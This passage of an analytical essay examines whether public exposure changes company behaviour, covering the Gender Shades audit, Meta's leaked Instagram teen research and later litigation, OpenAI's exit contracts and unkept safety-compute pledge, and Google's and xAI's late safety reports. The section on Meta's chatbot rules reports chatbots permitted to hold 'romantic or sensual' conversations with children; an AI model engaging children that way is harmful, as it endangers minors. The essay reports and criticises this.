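Companies later withdrew some of the software that the audit had led them to improve. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by Buolamwini's campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 2023 IBM no longer made facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft had announced that it would retire gender classification. Google, whose software neither audit had tested, dropped gender labels from its image-labelling service in 2020, saying that nobody can infer gender from appearance alone.

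### Why repair was attractive

The flaw was cheap to fix. Microsoft expanded its training and test data, collected more photographs with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. One of its researchers called this mainly a technical challenge. The repairs also cut the three companies' total error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. A software company could release a better version, whereas Volkswagen had no cheap repair for its diesels and could not admit the problem without confessing to a crime.

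Outsiders could measure the flaw without a leak or a court order. The researchers sent photographs to the classifiers and recorded the answers, as any paying developer could, and they could repeat the test after a repair. Vaguer claims would not have helped the companies, because the researchers were testing the products rather than the claims. To avoid another bad result, a company had to improve its classifier or stop selling it.

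The first audit also ranked three competitors on a single measure. Raji and Buolamwini argue that the ranking itself created pressure, because once one company improves, the others look worse if they do nothing. Unlike European car buyers, a developer choosing a gender classifier in 2018 could switch to a clearly better product, since Microsoft's classifier made far fewer mistakes than IBM's on darker-skinned women.

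Companies judged by a single number also have an incentive to improve that number and little else. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the companies might have tuned their software to perform well on this kind of photograph, and NIST's results show that large racial differences remained common in facial recognition after the gender classifiers had improved. Efforts to fix the software could also cause harm. To build a new database meant to represent human faces better, IBM used a million photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

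## Meta: leaked documents about children's safety

Anyone could test a gender classifier by sending it photographs, but only Facebook's staff could open its surveys and slides about Instagram's effect on teenagers. The public first learned what Facebook knew from a leak. Insiders and reporters have since published several more sets of documents about children on the company's apps. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, changed some products, disputed much of what the documents seemed to show, and in August 2026 agreed to pay American states at least $12 billion.

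### What the researchers found and what executives said

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to Congress, the press and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. The documents included 19 studies of teenagers' health, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). On 14 September the *Wall Street Journal* described some of this research in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021).

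Instagram's researchers had run focus groups, diary studies and surveys. They wrote on a slide in 2019, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. The researchers thought most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others. But they concluded that this comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat, so the company could not blame the problem on social media in general.

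Executives were more reassuring in public. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a congressional hearing in March 2021 that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that its effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Two senators asked for the internal research in August. Facebook sent them a six-page letter without any of the studies, and said it kept the research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

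Both executives misled the public by what they left out, as in the greenwash that Lyon and Maxwell describe. Neither had said anything plainly false, since social apps can help some people, and an effect can be small on average while a minority suffers badly. A critic can expose such an omission only by obtaining the missing information.

### Facebook's reply

Instagram's first response was to "stand by this research", as its head of public policy put it in *Using research to improve your experience* (Newton, 2021). Twelve days later, Facebook's head of research argued in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that the *Journal* had misread it. The post said the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. Of that group, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the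 slide's other 11 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Teenagers who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram made up about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 26 of 2,605 people.

Much of this was fair. Outside researchers also thought the data were thin, and one widely reported figure on body image came from only 150 respondents, according to Michigan Public (2021). The surveys asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them, which cannot establish its effects. Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* reports that Facebook's head of safety told senators that the work was "not causal research". However, that weakness applies equally to the 11 issues on which Instagram came out well. Facebook's own researchers had written the claim about one in three teen girls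 without the qualification, so the *Journal* had not invented it.

Public exposure led Facebook to publish more of its research. In August senators had received none of the studies, but on 29 September the company released two full slide decks with its own annotations. Readers could then check both the newspaper's account and Facebook's against the slides.

### New settings for teenagers

Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. Mosseri told the *Journal* that the plan was still going ahead, then paused it on 27 September. The article and the row that followed were probably decisive, though members of Congress had criticised the plan in March and state attorneys general had objected in May. The product also had no users yet, so pausing it cost Facebook no existing revenue.

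The main product changed more slowly. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit messages from strangers, in September 2024, three years after the leak and after dozens of states had sued. Cayce Savage, who studied children's safety in Meta's virtual-reality products until 2023, told the Senate that Instagram made educating parents a priority only after Haugen's 2021 disclosures (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). But she also said that Meta tends to respond to scrutiny by rushing out features it knows are insufficient and largely unused, then advertising them.

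According to the leaked documents, Facebook tested hiding the number of likes on a photo, in an experiment called Project Daisy, and found no improvement in users' overall well-being. Executives argued for launching it anyway, saying the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Instagram made it an option in May 2021, and Mosseri admitted publicly that it had changed little about how people felt. Five years later, the states' settlement with Meta included a ban on showing like counts to under-18s.

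### Why few customers left

Wells and colleagues put Facebook's annual revenue, nearly all from advertising, at more than $100 billion in 2021. Fortune (2026) reported $201 billion for 2025. By Meta's count, the number of people using at least one of its apps each day rose from 2.81 billion in September 2021 to 3.54 billion in September 2025. Both figures might have grown faster without the leaks, and the user count does not show what teenagers did, but the growth rules out a large, lasting boycott.

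Studies of reputational penalties suggest that companies suffer when they mistreat their own customers. Teenagers used Instagram but did not pay for it, and the advertisers who did pay had no reason to fear being harmed themselves. Leaving Instagram was also harder than changing banks, because teenagers' friends were there. Teenagers told Facebook's researchers that they disliked how much time they spent on the app but felt they "have to be present".

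### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. One passage allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. The document listed approvals from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist.

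After Reuters sent questions early that month, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. When the story came out on 14 August, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were errors, inconsistent with the company's policies, and had been removed. He acknowledged that Meta had not enforced those policies consistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version.

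Official inquiries followed quickly. On 15 August Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. His office's *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025) sets out his demand for every draft of the rules and for the drafts of Meta's statements to users, advertisers and Congress about children's safety. In September the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Meta and six other companies to answer questions about chatbots and children for a study, not an enforcement case.

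This is one of the clearest cases of exposure changing a company's policy. No court or regulator had acted on the document when Meta deleted the passages, so the reporter's questions were almost certainly the cause. Less specific pressure had not been enough. Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, according to a later letter from his office, and the *Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Written permission is harder for a company to explain away than a chatbot's behaviour, which it can blame on a malfunction.

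Deleting a sentence is also about the easiest fix a company can make. Raji and Buolamwini could repeat their audit, but Reuters could not compare the old rules with the new ones. Even the new rules would not have shown how the chatbots behaved.

### From leaks to verdicts

In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram, citing the published research. Many of them sued Meta in October 2023, and others sued in their own state courts. The first big results came in 2026.

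| Date | Plaintiff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico (jury) | Meta to pay $375 million in penalties |
| 25 March | A woman in California (jury) | $6 million, 70% of it from Meta and the rest from Google |
| 21 May | A Kentucky school district | Settled before trial |
| 6 August | New Mexico (judge) | Meta to pay a further $567 million |
| 26 August | 47 states | Settlement of $12.19 billion, rising to $17.1 billion on certain conditions |

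New Mexico's case dealt directly with safety statements. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records a jury trial on the state's consumer-protection claims, then a trial before a judge on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements. The penalty it awarded equalled about 16 hours of the company's 2025 revenue. That was less than a fifth of what the state wanted, and Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading, according to The Durango Herald.

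In August the judge added $567 million, mostly for treating young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s. PPC Land (2026) reports that he refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. Meta said it would appeal.

The trial of the states' joint case began on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the full $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms and payouts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Headlines gave higher totals, from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. The guaranteed amount is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The states had been seeking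 around $200 billion, according to the Associated Press (2026). Meta's shares rose 2.3% on the morning of the settlement, as The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) notes, probably because investors had feared something worse.

Meta settled while denying wrongdoing, so the states never got a verdict on whether it had lied to them. The settlement would still constrain what it can say. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists an injunction against further false or misleading statements about safety features, and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general. Under-18s would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent could lift. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit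 would drop to one hour. Meta has a reason to want that condition, since teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The deal still needed court approval when the states announced it, and it leaves thousands of suits by families and school districts unresolved, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

Haugen may deserve some of the credit for this. Lawyers learned from her leak that the research existed, and lawsuits let them demand documents that no reporter had seen. Juries then saw some of Meta's own work. One exhibit in Lanier's *Written Testimony* (2026) is an internal diagram of a feedback loop between social media use and poor mental health, which identifies adolescents and girls as at particular risk. On this reading, exposure worked, but slowly and through the courts.

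Some of the lawsuits would probably have come without the leak. YouTube, Snap and TikTok had no comparable leak, yet they were also defendants in the Kentucky case and settled before Meta did, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). New Mexico's case was also partly about child sexual exploitation, which was not the subject of the Instagram research. The leak probably made the cases against Meta stronger and more numerous, but nobody can say how much of the $12.19 billion it accounts for. Its effect also took years. A girl who was 13 when the *Journal* published its article was 17 or 18 when the states settled, and would soon be too old for the new limits to cover her.

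### Research that Meta's lawyers did not want

The documents that helped the plaintiffs existed because Facebook had chosen to study teenagers and record its findings. A company whose research is used as evidence against it may decide to do less research as a result, and several former employees say this happened at Meta.

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research since 2021, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). One of them, Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told senators in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that the company responded to Haugen's disclosures by telling researchers how to write reports and locking down the internal groups where they shared data. His survey of Meta's virtual-reality headset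 users found that 44% reported some kind of harm, from rudeness to sexual advances, in the previous three weeks. He said Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to have.

Savage had a similar experience. A lawyer reviewed everything she did, and the company did not let her measure how many children were harmed in virtual reality. Scrutiny grew so quickly that she doubted she could have published her early 2022 reports in early 2023. Researchers heard that the restrictions were meant to protect them by keeping them out of any future leaks.

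Meta called the claims "nonsense", according to Fox News. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including youth safety since 2022. It also denied that lawyers edited results, and said privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that nobody had alleged a blanket ban, that the whistleblowers had done many of the 180 studies themselves, and that in the disputed case the child's mother had consented. The number of studies doesn't settle the matter, because Meta gave no comparable figure for the years before the leak, and all 180 could have left out the question Savage wanted to ask.

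Court records support part of the researchers' account. The District of Columbia, which was suing Meta, obtained four internal documents that Meta then tried to take back as confidential legal advice. D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, describes two in which researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta did not dispute the messages' accuracy. The judge ruled that the documents lost their protection because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice for a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, but she did not decide whether it had.

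Two California courts looked at the same documents in January 2026 and disagreed with her. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court found no evidence that Meta had destroyed anything, since the versions from before and after the advice both survived. In July the District's appeals court left the original ruling in place because it contained no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision does not fully endorse the ruling.

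The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal litigation over teenagers had begun. They show lawyers reacting to lawsuits, so they are not evidence of what the leak did by itself. The evidence for the year between the leak and the first document is mainly the researchers' testimony, and whistleblowers are probably less happy with the company than most staff. But six of the researchers described much the same controls in sworn declarations, and the documents fit what they said. Meta very probably did put sensitive research under tighter legal control, though how much less it learned as a result is unknown.

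The two readings of the case are compatible, and the first helps to explain the second. Leaked research is dangerous to a company largely because plaintiffs can use it, so the more effective exposure is in court, the more reason companies have to avoid research that might produce damaging findings. The law gives them considerable room to do so. One of the California courts held that lawyers' advice on the direction of future research stays confidential as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Deleting a damaging survey risks heavy sanctions, which a company can avoid by not running the survey.

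A company that doesn't look for harm is worse for the public than one that finds harm and keeps quiet. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a manager who stays silent may still know about the failure and can fix it. If Meta stopped measuring harm to children, its executives could sincerely say they knew of no serious problem, and its engineers would not know what to repair. AI developers, some of which face lawsuits over their chatbots, have a similar reason to avoid tests that might produce alarming results.

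Restricting research did not prevent disclosures, however. The six researchers gave Congress thousands of pages, and the attempts to control their work caused a separate scandal. The proposed settlement would give its auditor wide access to information that Meta already has, but none of the terms that California announced would require the company to keep surveying teenagers about how Instagram makes them feel.

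## OpenAI in 2024: exit contracts and the computing pledge

While Meta's lawyers limited what its researchers could study and write down, OpenAI limited what people could say after they left. Until May 2024 it pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they refused. Four days after exposing these contracts, reporters revealed that OpenAI had not kept a safety pledge. In July 2023 it had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but the researchers never got it. OpenAI withdrew the contract terms within six days of the first article. It did not answer questions about the computing power, and by then it had disbanded the team.

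The pledge was a voluntary safety commitment. The contracts instead affected who could check OpenAI's safety statements, since former employees know how the company works and no longer have a job there to lose.

### A lifelong promise not to criticise

OpenAI employees often get most of their expected pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests, meaning that they earn it, on a schedule set by their contract. They tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. OpenAI was a private company, valued at about $80 billion, so they could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, called a tender offer.

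*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published in the online magazine Vox on 17 May, revealed that departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or signed and broke it. The agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, confirmed that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

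Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had signed. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay, the agreements silenced hundreds of people, and many current employees did not realise this.

OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. Asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

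### The signatures

On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. One was a separation letter that gave people 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it. The incorporation papers of the company that held the equity let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could take part in tender offers. Altman had signed those papers on 10 April 2023.

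The leaked emails showed how OpenAI used these powers. In two cases it gave former employees seven days to sign a long and complex agreement. When one of them asked for another week, a representative insisted on the deadline. After another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that he could not sell it in future tender offers. Equity that can't be sold is worth little, so he was still under pressure to sign, and OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity back.

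The signatures proved that senior executives had approved the terms, but not that Altman knew about the equity clause, because a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading it. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". By its own account, then, OpenAI had known for weeks, and it had apparently released nobody. Altman's apology on 18 May had asked worried former employees to contact him. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees itself, saying that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also dropped those terms from its standard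 paperwork.

Publicity very probably caused this, since the decision to release people who had already signed came only after the documents appeared. OpenAI may have been about to correct its forms anyway, as Altman said. Fear of a lawsuit may also have contributed, since an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", although the terms had carried that legal risk for five years.

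### What the release left out, and what Anthropic changed

OpenAI did not release former employees from mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI also made no firm promise about tender offers, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as others and that it did not expect this to change.

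Former staff could now criticise OpenAI but still could not publish its confidential information. In June a group of current and former employees released an open letter about the risks of AI and the limits on what they could say. In the accompanying news story, Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the charges were thin because other agreements stopped the signatories from saying more. Outsiders mostly need evidence to check a safety statement, and whistleblower law only later began to protect some of the people who could supply it.

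In a letter dated 1 July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) raised the same issue in a letter to Altman a month later. OpenAI had already withdrawn the terms that Vox exposed, so neither letter could have prompted that decision.

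The story also seems to have affected a competitor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that summer that his company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, which offer some departing staff extra pay. It had been removing them since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo. Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, so people who refused to sign risked much less than at OpenAI. McCandlish did not deny that some agreements had been confidential, and said that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

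This looks like general deterrence, and the timing makes coincidence unlikely. But Anthropic started changing its contracts without telling the public, and acknowledged the old terms only after outsiders raised them.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team was meant to find ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than all humans combined, which OpenAI said might threaten humanity. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over the next four years. Compute is computing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team, which had about 25 other members by the time it ended.

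Both of the team's leaders resigned the week Piper's first article appeared. On 17 May, Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. The same day, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune on 21 May, drew on accounts from six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, provided far less, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OODA Loop carried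 a similar account from a team member, possibly one of the same six people, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start. That account is more damaging to OpenAI, because a company that ignores a promise from the first day is more likely to have made it in bad faith.

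One of the sources told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, so it is hard to say exactly what the company had promised. If it had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge could have meant giving the team 20,000 chips in each of the four years, 5,000 in each year, or 1,000 a year for three years and 17,000 in the fourth. The 20% was also based only on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had a million chips, even 20,000 would be only 2% of the total.

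According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That breaks the promise if OpenAI owed either 20% or 5% each year. But if OpenAI could provide most of the computing in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, it was still on schedule when it disbanded the team. OpenAI could also argue that its other safety research counts towards the total. Few readers in 2023 would have understood the pledge that way, but an outsider would need the company's internal records to refute the argument.

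OpenAI did not make this argument to Kahn because it did not respond to his questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already replied to Leike's posts. They thanked him, said that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Such a change of research strategy can be defended, but they did not say what had happened to the 20%. Two years later Altman told *The New Yorker* only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

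### What the courts heard

Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its non-profit mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court for permission to file a brief making the same accusation, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone bound by the old exit terms would have put their equity at risk by signing it. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit practices. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration gave one side's view in a lawsuit, so it remains unclear what Altman knew.

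The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its computing pledge. Before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026).

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve another safety team, the AGI Readiness Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person.) The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. So the publicity about Superalignment in May had not stopped OpenAI from closing a second safety team later that year.

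### Who could make OpenAI pay

The exit terms threatened everyone who worked at OpenAI, because engineers and salespeople would also leave one day and have to sign or risk losing much of what they had earned. Vox's sources said the news caused a "firestorm" inside the company. It also gave anyone with a job offer from OpenAI a reason to value the equity in it less, which a company competing for scarce researchers couldn't sustain for long.

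OpenAI's executives also knew what an angry staff could do. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, employees revolted, and he arranged to take most of them with him to Microsoft. The board gave way and most of its members resigned. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe a later dispute in which employees used their influence again.

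The unkept pledge, by contrast, did not harm most employees. It directly affected a team of about 25, and the people whom better research might one day protect are mostly outside OpenAI. Some colleagues probably benefited, because their projects could use the chips that Superalignment did not get. This fits the British study of financial firms, in which companies lost reputation when they harmed customers or investors but not when they harmed outsiders.

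Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). But a resignation hurts a company only if it wants to keep the person, and OpenAI had just disbanded the team that most needed the promised computing power. The departures also left fewer people inside to ask for it. In Johnson's study of workplace safety, publicity worked where unions gave workers strength in numbers. A few dozen specialists in a large company don't have that strength on their own.

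The evidence about the computing pledge was also weaker. Vox could print the exit terms with the signatures underneath, so nobody could dispute their wording. Kahn had consistent accounts from six people, but they were anonymous and the pledge had several possible meanings. Some of his sources withheld their names because they feared losing their vested equity under the exit contracts.

Keeping the pledge would also have required OpenAI to give up far more. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, so dropping the threat lost it no money, only some control over what former staff said. Honouring the pledge in full would have meant taking many chips away from the models and products it was racing to release.

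All these differences made OpenAI more likely to give way on the contracts, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The most important was probably how much OpenAI would have had to give up. A leaked budget could have proved that the team was short of chips, but managers would still have wanted those chips for the next model. To change the managers' minds, employees outside the team would have had to threaten to leave over computing power that many of them wanted for their own work.

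## Google and xAI: late safety reports and missed thresholds

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's computing pledge without seeing its internal budgets, but they can check some other AI safety promises from public information. A missing report is easy to notice, and if a company promises not to release a model that does badly on a named test, and then publishes the score, anyone can compare the two. Two small watchdogs routinely make such checks: the Midas Project, which logs policy changes and violations on a dashboard called Watchtower, and AI Lab Watch, run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which tracks the companies' safety practices more broadly. In 2025 and early 2026, these watchdogs, reporters and campaigners accused Google and xAI of breaking several promises, most of which no law yet enforced.

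### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of promises that the release appeared to break. Google had promised in its White House commitment to report on major new models. It had also signed a voluntary G7 code that calls for public reports on what a system can and cannot do. At Seoul, it had agreed to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in them.

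On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the production version launched. But according to TIME, Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

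The first model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google expanded it into a 17-page document that described specific evaluations. Google had found that the model was significantly better in areas including hacking, but not dangerously so. Criticism probably led Google to publish the card earlier than planned, because the model was still a preview and Doshi had said the card would wait for the production launch. But some of the work must already have been under way, since Google had told the reporters before their article appeared that a report was coming.

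Whether Google broke its promise to publish is debatable, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. Most readers would expect a safety report by the time the public can use the model, since that is when they need it. But Google could publish a month after release and still argue that it had complied, whereas a drug company with overdue trial results has missed a legal deadline.

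The evidence was stronger on outside testing. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. The April document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

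Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", as part of their development. It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside groups including Apollo Research, but that UK AISI had received the model only after its public release. Most people who read only the first statement would have assumed that UK AISI tested the model before release.

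The letter therefore helped bring out a fact that reporters had failed to get in April, but it had little other visible effect. Members of parliament had more success with British universities over late trial results, though those universities depend partly on public money. The 60 signatories controlled nothing that Google needed, and the government had delayed its own plans to regulate AI.

PauseAI singled out Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because some of OpenAI's other models were better.

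### The Deep Think update

Google published its later reports sooner and included more in them. In 2025 it gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own model card. That November, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), a separate document on severe risks. The criticism may have contributed to this improvement, but so may regulation. California had passed SB 53 in September, and a European code of practice was placing similar duties on companies that signed it.

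The next dispute was harder for outsiders to settle. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for this update.

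Google first answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and the public had used an unannounced model for a week.

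The inference is plausible. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the model the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series. But neither source establishes which model was answering Deep Think's users on 12 February. The jump in the test score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Deep Think would score higher than the standard model just by reasoning for longer.

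Google may have kept its promise even if Gallagher is right. The words she quotes commit it to running evaluations, and it said it had run some. Outsiders could not tell what those evaluations covered or when they took place. SB 53 had been in force for six weeks, so Google also had a legal reason to say it had followed its framework.

The wait for a relevant safety document fell from weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to days for Deep Think. But while anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, only Google knew which model Deep Think was running. Google revised its framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the Frontier Risk site, judged the new version an improvement but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

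### xAI's framework

xAI never joined the White House commitments, but under its Seoul pledge it owed a safety framework by February 2025. On 10 February xAI (2025) published a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline. It also noted that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk, which was a core part of the Seoul agreement, according to the news story *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*.

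xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline. Gallagher puts the delay at six months, but that is roughly how late xAI was under the Seoul agreement.

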